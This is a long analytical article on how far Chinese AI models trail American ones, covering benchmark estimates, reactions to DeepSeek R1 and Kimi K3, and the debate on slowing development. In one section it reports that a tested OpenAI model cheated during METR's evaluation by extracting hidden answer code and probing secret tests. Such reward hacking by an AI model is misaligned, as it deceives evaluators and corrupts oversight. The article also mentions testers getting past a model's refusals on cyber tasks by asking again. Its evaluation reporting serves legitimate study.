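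Secret tests can also leak in a way that favours American companies. Truong and colleagues point out that a tester who uses a developer's online service must send the developer every question, and the developer may keep them. In its July assessment of another Chinese model, CAISI reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through such services but ran the Chinese models on its own servers. If those questions ended up in training data, only the American models would gain. There is no evidence that this has happened.

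### The estimates current in late 2026

Several other groups publish estimates, and most compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. Since the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, this is roughly a comparison between the two countries.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only models' ability to attack computer systems in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). CAISI evaluated another Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), using most of the same tests as before but without ARC-AGI-2. Artificial Analysis ranks models on an index that it does not convert into months, but yaroslavvb (2026) did so in *How far behind is open-source AI?* by counting the time since a closed model first reached the same score. More recent figures come from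 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, and from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, which also reports an estimate by Mozilla.

| Date (2026) | Author | Models compared | Measure | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | 16 benchmarks in five fields | About 8 |
| May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight with best closed | Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
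| June | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 with closed models | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American models | 15 benchmarks; cyber tests separately | About 6 overall, 4 on cyber (from release dates) |
| September | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight with the best models | Not given | 3 to 6 |
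| September | Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 |
| October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 with closed models | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| Late 2026 | Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | None given; scores of 47 and 65 |
| Late 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese with Western models | Forecast | Up to 9 |

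Much of the disagreement comes from what each measure includes. According to scaling01, short programming problems and tasks for agents (models that carry out a series of steps on their own) make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index instead estimates how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. By scaling01's calculation, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was about one and a half months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on Epoch AI's.

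A model can also lag further on some tasks than on others within a single field. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was level with models four months older on 70 short cyber tasks. But on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark takes this as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores suggest. AISI is more cautious because it had only a few simulated networks and could not tell whether a model had stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it struggles to carry out a long plan.

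The measured gap also depends on the day it is calculated. It is smallest on the day the rival releases a model, then grows until the next release because the rival's best model stays the same as time passes. CAISI and yaroslavvb count from release dates. Epoch AI averages over every day, including those just before a new model arrives, which should make its gap longer. Its figure is still only half of CAISI's, which shows how much the choice of tests matters.

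The nine months in the last row is a forecast by Tom's Hardware, which gives no calculation for it. The article argues that the gap could grow from Mozilla's figure of three to six months because the United States has tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and American developers are making distillation harder. It also cites Epoch AI for a gap in "intelligence" of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but this is probably the October figure, which concerned only cyber ability. A reader who saw both articles might count one finding about hacking as two findings about AI in general.

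### Errors that push one way

Collecting more results does not remove a bias, and comparisons of AI models have biases in both directions.

Letting developers choose the benchmarks makes their models look better. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, placed the model's programming ability between that of Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks old. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on PortBench and found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old. An American who believed Z.ai's claim would overestimate the Chinese model.

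Weak elicitation, meaning a failure to draw out everything a model can do, has the opposite effect. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answers. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it, a large difference for a change of format, and CAISI could detect this only because Z.ai had published the prompt. AISI says that it made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models it tested, so its results probably understate their capabilities slightly. DeepSeek V4 Pro also refused a few of AISI's cyber tasks at first, and the testers got round this by asking again.

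Equal effort can also be hard to define. AISI gave every model the same limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) for each simulated attack. A run cost roughly $85 with the American model Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model V4 Pro, so an attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run. Repeated runs would help with steps that V4 Pro manages occasionally, though not with steps it can never manage. A test with equal spending might therefore show a smaller gap than AISI's test with equal token limits.

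### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these estimates leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI warns that its index may understate the gap partly because leading closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons.

Anthropic launched its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026, but according to scaling01 its employees had been using a version of it since 24 February. Anyone who dated American progress by the launch was about six weeks late. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic has been gaining 25 points a year on Epoch AI's index if Mythos Preview is included, and 18 if it is not. Epoch AI had not scored the model, so scaling01 converted the result from Anthropic's own index.

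The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, that OpenAI had published hundreds of manuscripts by a model that nobody outside the company could use. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, so rivals can confirm those results without trusting OpenAI. But the manuscripts do not show how many problems the model failed to solve or how much help it had, and they include no score that could be placed on CAISI's or Epoch AI's scale. Rivals can tell that the best public models lag behind the best unreleased ones, but not by how many months.

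Rivals know about their own unreleased models but not each other's, which can make both too optimistic about their relative positions. Suppose an American company's public model is six months ahead of its Chinese rival's. The American company also has an unreleased model four months ahead of its public one, and the Chinese company has one two months ahead of its own. The true gap is eight months. The American company counts only its own unreleased model and estimates ten months, while the Chinese company counts only its own and estimates four. Their estimates differ by six months even though both interpreted the public evidence correctly.

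### One model, three measurements

Direct access to a model removes some of these problems but doesn't guarantee a precise measurement. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with better access than a foreign rival could expect. OpenAI gave METR the final model, as well as a version without the usual guardrails and the model's raw reasoning.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. On others, it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. METR therefore had to decide how to score successes achieved by cheating.

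| How METR marks cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

None of the rules for scoring cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to do it honestly, so marking the attempt as a failure may understate its ability and marking it as a success may overstate it. Discarding the attempts left METR without any data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

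If time horizons double about every four months, as scaling01 says they do for software tasks, going from 11.3 to 71 hours would take between ten and eleven months, and going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take more than eighteen. The choice of marking rule therefore changes the estimate by more than the gap that CAISI found between China and the United States. METR says that none of the three values is a robust measurement, so it relied mostly on other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

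A foreign government would have a further reason to doubt the evaluation, because METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but also that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Disclosures that would narrow the error

More results of the same kind would add little, since random error in CAISI's estimate already amounts to less than a month. The lack of evidence about developers' best unreleased models matters more, because outsiders cannot tell how much error it causes. Evaluators with access to those models could publish one score for each, on a scale that others already use.

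An agreed set of tests would help with the dispute over V4 Pro, where DeepSeek's and CAISI's figures differ by six months. Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions secret but publishing the test's design, including what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, works this way. Rival governments could go further and each write half of the questions. The British and American institutes already test models together, as they did with Kimi K3 in July, but they are allies and don't need to convince each other.

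Testers could also publish how they marked doubtful attempts and, where it is safe, the records of those attempts. A rival who disagreed with METR's usual rule could then score the attempts by a different one. Developers can help prevent underestimates by publishing the prompts and settings that work best with their models, as Z.ai did, though a developer that wants its models to look weak will not publish them.

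These disclosures mainly show the level a rival has reached. To measure its rate of progress, observers need dated results from the same tests over a long period, but testers keep changing their tests as models outgrow them. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use in June, while the best Chinese model scored 47 on the version in use a few months later. The later score was lower because the company had revised the index, not because Chinese models had become worse.

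Partly for this reason, observers disagree about whether the gap is growing. AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks had shrunk from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch AI put the overall gap at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. By extending trend lines, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch AI's.

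A rival's rate of progress matters because the gap is usually measured as the time since the leader was where the rival is now. A government deciding how long it can spend on safety testing needs to know how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present level. These two times are equal only if the rival is progressing as fast as the leader did. Using trends on Epoch AI's index, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models were about six months behind in July 2026, but did not expect them to match Mythos Preview until March 2027, eleven months after its launch. The 90 per cent range for that wait was about nine to fourteen months.

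## What observers concluded from Chinese AI releases in 2025 and 2026

Two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, changed what many Americans said about China's progress within days of their release. Officials and analysts stated their views both before and after each release, so we can compare their statements. But everyone heard the news at once, so unlike the experiments on firms, these cases have no control group to show what people would have said without the news.

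### DeepSeek R1

*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead. The lead was already shrinking before DeepSeek's R1. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told senators that it had been "comfortable" in 2020 but had begun to narrow significantly by 2024 (*White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead*, The Star, 2025). Even so, many people still thought no Chinese company could match the best American ones.

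R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had first released as a preview four months earlier.

Much of the shock concerned cost. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1, put the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but others repeated the figure as the cost of R1 itself. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, contrasts DeepSeek's "just $6 million" with the tens of millions that American companies were spending. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $61 million to buy at $30,000 each.

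Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest such loss in American history. Investors seem to have concluded that good AI would need fewer chips. That is a belief about the cost of AI, so the fall in Nvidia's shares does not show how far behind investors thought China was.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 AI's Sputnik moment, and many people concluded that China had caught up. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, pointed out that R1 matched only OpenAI's second-best model. OpenAI had announced a much stronger one, o3, a few weeks before R1 came out. Later measurements by Epoch AI show that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. If the true gap was six months, an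 observer who changed their estimate from a year to zero after R1 would have been about as wrong as before.

People who already knew DeepSeek had less to learn from its releases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that his company had for over a year considered DeepSeek the most likely leader in China. He said the news for everyone else was that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier.

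Observers disagreed about how policy should respond to the release. Amodei argued that it made controls on chip exports to China more important, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the controls had failed. Goldstein and Salib argued that if the United States and China really were level, they should race less. In their analogy, the winner of a ten-mile footrace gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might reasonably run, but two runners at the starting line would do better to agree to cancel the race.

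In the race models, by contrast, two rivals who know that they are level take the greatest risks. The results differ because the runners can cancel the race and competitors in the models cannot. In practice, each government would need to know that the other had really stopped. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory that stays ahead of everyone else, so that each side would mainly have to watch for a secret project stronger than the laboratory's own. Their plan would reduce the amount of checking, but governments would still have to do the hardest part, which is finding such a project.

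### Kimi K3

By the summer of 2026, American officials and companies were taking comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its parameters on 27 July. Arena, where people compare models' work without knowing which model produced it, ranked K3 first for front-end code, which controls the visible part of a website. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, K3 scored 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

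Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* first says that the lead "is gone", but a few lines later says only that the American cushion "may have collapsed". Its evidence was mainly Arena's rankings and a lower price. Moonshot's own results for K3 did not support the headline either. scaling01 counted 35 benchmarks in the company's announcement, and K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12. The list included no tests of hacking, biology or chemistry, and little mathematics. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, K3 got about 39 per cent right, behind an American model seven months older.

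Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that Kimi K3 had been available for only hours and warned that early benchmarks might exaggerate how well it would do real work.

Officials responded before better evidence was available. On 17 July David Sacks, a White House adviser, said K3 showed that the United States could lose the race by "tying itself in knots" with rules (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). Five days later Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, or training K3 on the American model's outputs, and within hours Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. DW reported that Donald Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models.

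### The joint assessment

On 23 July the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published the first official measurement, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two tests. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and scores how far a model gets towards taking control of the program. The other test is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI had used on earlier models. The table gives the institutes' figures, with the American ExploitBench score taken from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

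| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (best earlier open-weight model) | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks in which the model gained full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | not given | 6 and 7 for the two strongest |

The assessment was narrow, and the institutes called it preliminary. K3's hosting limited which tests they could run. They based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, whereas other models' scores came from a larger and more varied set of tasks. The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had built in a path for attackers to find. The institutes did not test K3's general programming, mathematics or reasoning, the abilities behind most of the excitement.

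K3 may also be unusually weak at hacking. The Decoder suggests that if Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, it would have seen few about advanced attacks, because Anthropic blocks such requests. That would explain why K3 did well on general tests and badly on hacking tests, but it depends on the distillation charge, for which Kratsios published no evidence when he made it. If this explanation is right, K3's general ability is greater than its hacking results suggest, but Moonshot would have built a weaker model without American models to learn from.

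Officials used the assessment for different purposes. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, cited it as showing that K3 remained behind and that the United States still led in AI, a claim that went well beyond hacking. He had responded similarly to CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, saying in NIST's press release that "American AI dominates". That evaluation covered 19 benchmarks and, according to GovCon Exec's *NIST Review*, compared GPT-5 with models that included the original R1, which was by then more than half a year old.

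Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department in August and cited a different part of the assessment, which found that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks when testers asked it to. He also wrote that Chinese models might be only three to six months behind.

Both men were using accurate findings. K3 was well behind the best American models but was the most capable open-weight model at hacking that the institutes had tested. It completed the attack on the simulated network in one attempt in ten, and nobody can withdraw the model now that its parameters are public. The gap matters to someone judging a race, while K3's absolute ability matters more to a company whose network it might attack.

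### Corrected, overshot or split

Several people gave estimates around the time of the release. Bessent's comes from a clip in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported Amodei's, which concerned the most dangerous cyber abilities. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* summarises "China has caught up in frontier AI", a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the think tank AEI. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, writes the newsletter Interconnects. Chris McGuire gave his view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) covered an October forum where Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, spoke with Bajraktari,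 who runs a think tank on technological competition.

| Date (2026) | Who | How far behind they put China |
|---|---|---|
| May | Amodei | 6 to 12 months (cyber only) |
| June | Bessent | "Trailing substantially" |
| 16 July | | *Moonshot releases Kimi K3* |
| July | Fedasiuk | "A matter of weeks" |
| July | Lambert | About 3 to 5 months |
| 31 July | McGuire | 6 to 8 months |
| August | Khanna | Potentially 3 to 6 months |
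| October | Sullivan | About 6 months |
| October | Bajraktari | Behind, but increasingly "neck and neck" |

On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 put K3 about five months behind. By that measure, people who said the gap was weeks had underestimated it, and Lambert was about right. Estimates varied more after the release. Before it, most informed Americans put the gap at six to twelve months, and afterwards estimates ranged from a few weeks to eight months.

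One weakness of this record is that none of these people gives their own estimate from both before and after the release. Fedasiuk and Lambert compare their new figures with the old "conventional wisdom" or "debated" range, which may not have been what they believed. The release of a stronger Chinese model also changed the gap between public models, so someone who estimated it at eight months in May and five in July may have been right both times.

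The return to six months by October is also ambiguous. People may have recovered from an overreaction, or American developers may have pulled further ahead with the models they were finishing in July.

Observers disagreed partly because they relied on different tests. Fedasiuk's conclusion fits K3's high place on the Artificial Analysis index, on which scaling01 also found a lag of only about six weeks. Some of the disagreement may also come from repetition of the same claim. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, by Shen in the South China Morning Post, reported that K3 had cut the gap to "a matter of weeks", which is Fedasiuk's phrase. But Fedasiuk told Chow, less than a week after the release, that he didn't think "anybody truly knows what's going on".

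### Why a measured lag has not settled the matter

CAISI found Chinese models behind in its evaluations of DeepSeek in 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and in each of its 2026 evaluations. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked in late 2026 why such results had not ended the belief that China is catching up or winning. She argues that the belief rests on much more than test scores, and describes six arguments behind it. Three concern what goes into AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern its use (commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy).

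Qian argues that the return of a few famous researchers to China does not amount to an exodus. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much and have less computing power for experiments. 80,000 Hours gives a reason for more concern, which is that over half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China and a growing number stay there to work.

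China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it. Qian argues that the shortage of advanced chips and memory limits Chinese AI, so extra power cannot produce a lead. Her argument would weaken if China learned to make enough good chips, because cheap power would then be worth more.

The data argument is based on the assumption that a large population under surveillance produces better training material. Qian replies that only about 1.1 per cent of the text on the web is in Chinese, that Chinese companies seldom share data with one another, and that raw text matters less than it did. She cites an estimate that the first stage of training, which uses raw text, fell from 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent by late 2026, while the later stages, which need specialised material,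 rose from 5 to 55 per cent.

Adoption of Chinese AI is mixed. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate that about 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. But 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Qian thinks that many claims about China's advantages mistake the government's stated ambitions for results.

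She concludes that the problem is more psychological than technical. People afraid of losing a race seize on evidence that confirms the fear, and benchmark results cannot reassure those who also suspect that China has a secret advantage the benchmarks miss. The U.S. Air Force reasoned similarly in 1960, when it took the failure to find Soviet missiles as a sign that they were well hidden.

Her evidence for this diagnosis is weaker than her evidence on talent or electricity. She relies on conversations in Washington and public commentary, and has no survey showing how many people hold the belief or why. Some of them may be thinking about whether most of the world will use Chinese models. That is a reasonable worry, but comparing the best American model with the best Chinese one does not address it.

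### A small lead and a fast follower

Someone could also accept every measurement and still worry because a lag of six or seven months is short. Sacks has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". On this view, China does not need to catch up to be dangerous, because Chinese models will probably be able to do everything today's American models can by next year.

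Epoch AI's average lag of seven months fits both the view that Chinese models are behind and the view that they are keeping up. Chinese models have not caught up with American ones since 2023, as Qian emphasises, but the lag has stayed steady while the American frontier moved quickly.

China's dependence on American AI work weakens the case for alarm. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that leading American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation recovers about six and a half of those months for China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind. The follower can also read about methods that have already worked and buy older training data cheaply.

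If American companies held new models back for six months, Chinese laboratories would slow down too, because they would have six months' less new material to learn from. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the estimate for distillation relies on little evidence, some of it from DeepSeek's own experiments with R1, and American companies are now trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways round them.

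### How far the lead allows a slowdown

The estimate matters most in the debate on slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, partly because AI has begun to speed up its own development. Amodei says, in a passage Qian quotes, that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects that did not slow would otherwise pull ahead.

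Suppose the American lead is seven months and China continues at its present speed. The Americans could stop for seven months before China caught up, or work at half speed for fourteen months, losing half a month of their lead each month. Either way, they would delay their own progress by seven months. On this reasoning, someone who thinks China is a year behind will see plenty of room to slow down, while someone who thinks it is weeks behind will see none.

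Amodei also writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. That is more time than most estimates of the lead would allow, so by his own rule, American companies could gain that much time only if China also slowed or the lead grew. He wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible, and his plan ends with global coordination.

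The rule may be too strict. The room to slow down depends on how long China would need to reach the present American level. For Mythos Preview, scaling01 expected this to take eleven months from launch, longer than the usual estimate of the gap. The forecast also assumes that Chinese progress keeps its recent pace, but it might slow if there were less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that delaying releases might not shrink it at all. Parrack (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* because he thinks the main American advantage is about nine times as much computing power, not a few months of research.

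If an American company held a model back for six months of testing, its lead over Chinese rivals would appear six months shorter. scaling01 thinks this happened in July, and that nobody would have been talking about China catching up if OpenAI and Anthropic had released everything they had. A policy of delaying releases for testing could therefore lead the public to overestimate China, and politicians could cite that overestimate as a reason to abandon the policy.

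Better estimates alone would not settle the argument over slowing down. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to allow a slowdown, nobody gave her a clear answer, and the policies she saw implied that a larger lead was always better. Someone with no threshold in mind has no reason to change course when estimates become more accurate. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump rejected a slowdown even though he believed the United States was ahead, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

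Few people have tested the belief that China would race on regardless, which is separate from estimates of the gap. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology specialist, calls this belief one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries. Sullivan doubted in October that China was ready for an agreement to slow down, though he expected diplomacy eventually. More accurate estimates of the gap would not show who is right.

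### Chinese views of the American lead

Public Chinese estimates of the gap are harder to find. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), argued at an industry summit that the gap was widening. According to Stellar Moments, a website that summarises podcasts, he said that Chinese companies publish open models and flattering scores that "make ourselves feel good", while the real American frontier lies elsewhere. This account is second-hand, and one founder may not speak for the industry. Zhipu sounded more confident with customers, placing GLM-5.2's programming ability among that of Anthropic's latest models.

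Both statements could serve Zhipu's interests, since strong scores attract users and talk of a widening gap strengthens the case for more chips and state support. Americans therefore face the same difficulty in judging what Chinese developers believe as in judging what they can do.

The Chinese government's response to K3 focused on the accusation of copying. The Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Science and Technology Daily's *Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026) described the accusation and the threat of sanctions that followed as a "familiar" sequence. The dispute also affects estimates of the gap between the two countries, because if K3 owed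 little to American models, China's own ability is greater than Washington's account implies.

The reaction to Amodei's essay suggests that some in China think the American lead is meant to preserve American dominance. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state-run Global Times, which called the essay's proposal to slow down an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Four months before the essay, Anthropic had published a paper arguing that democracies must stay ahead and should not supply China with computing power that would help it catch up. A Chinese official who had read both could fully accept the American estimate of the gap and still see the proposal as a way of keeping it open.
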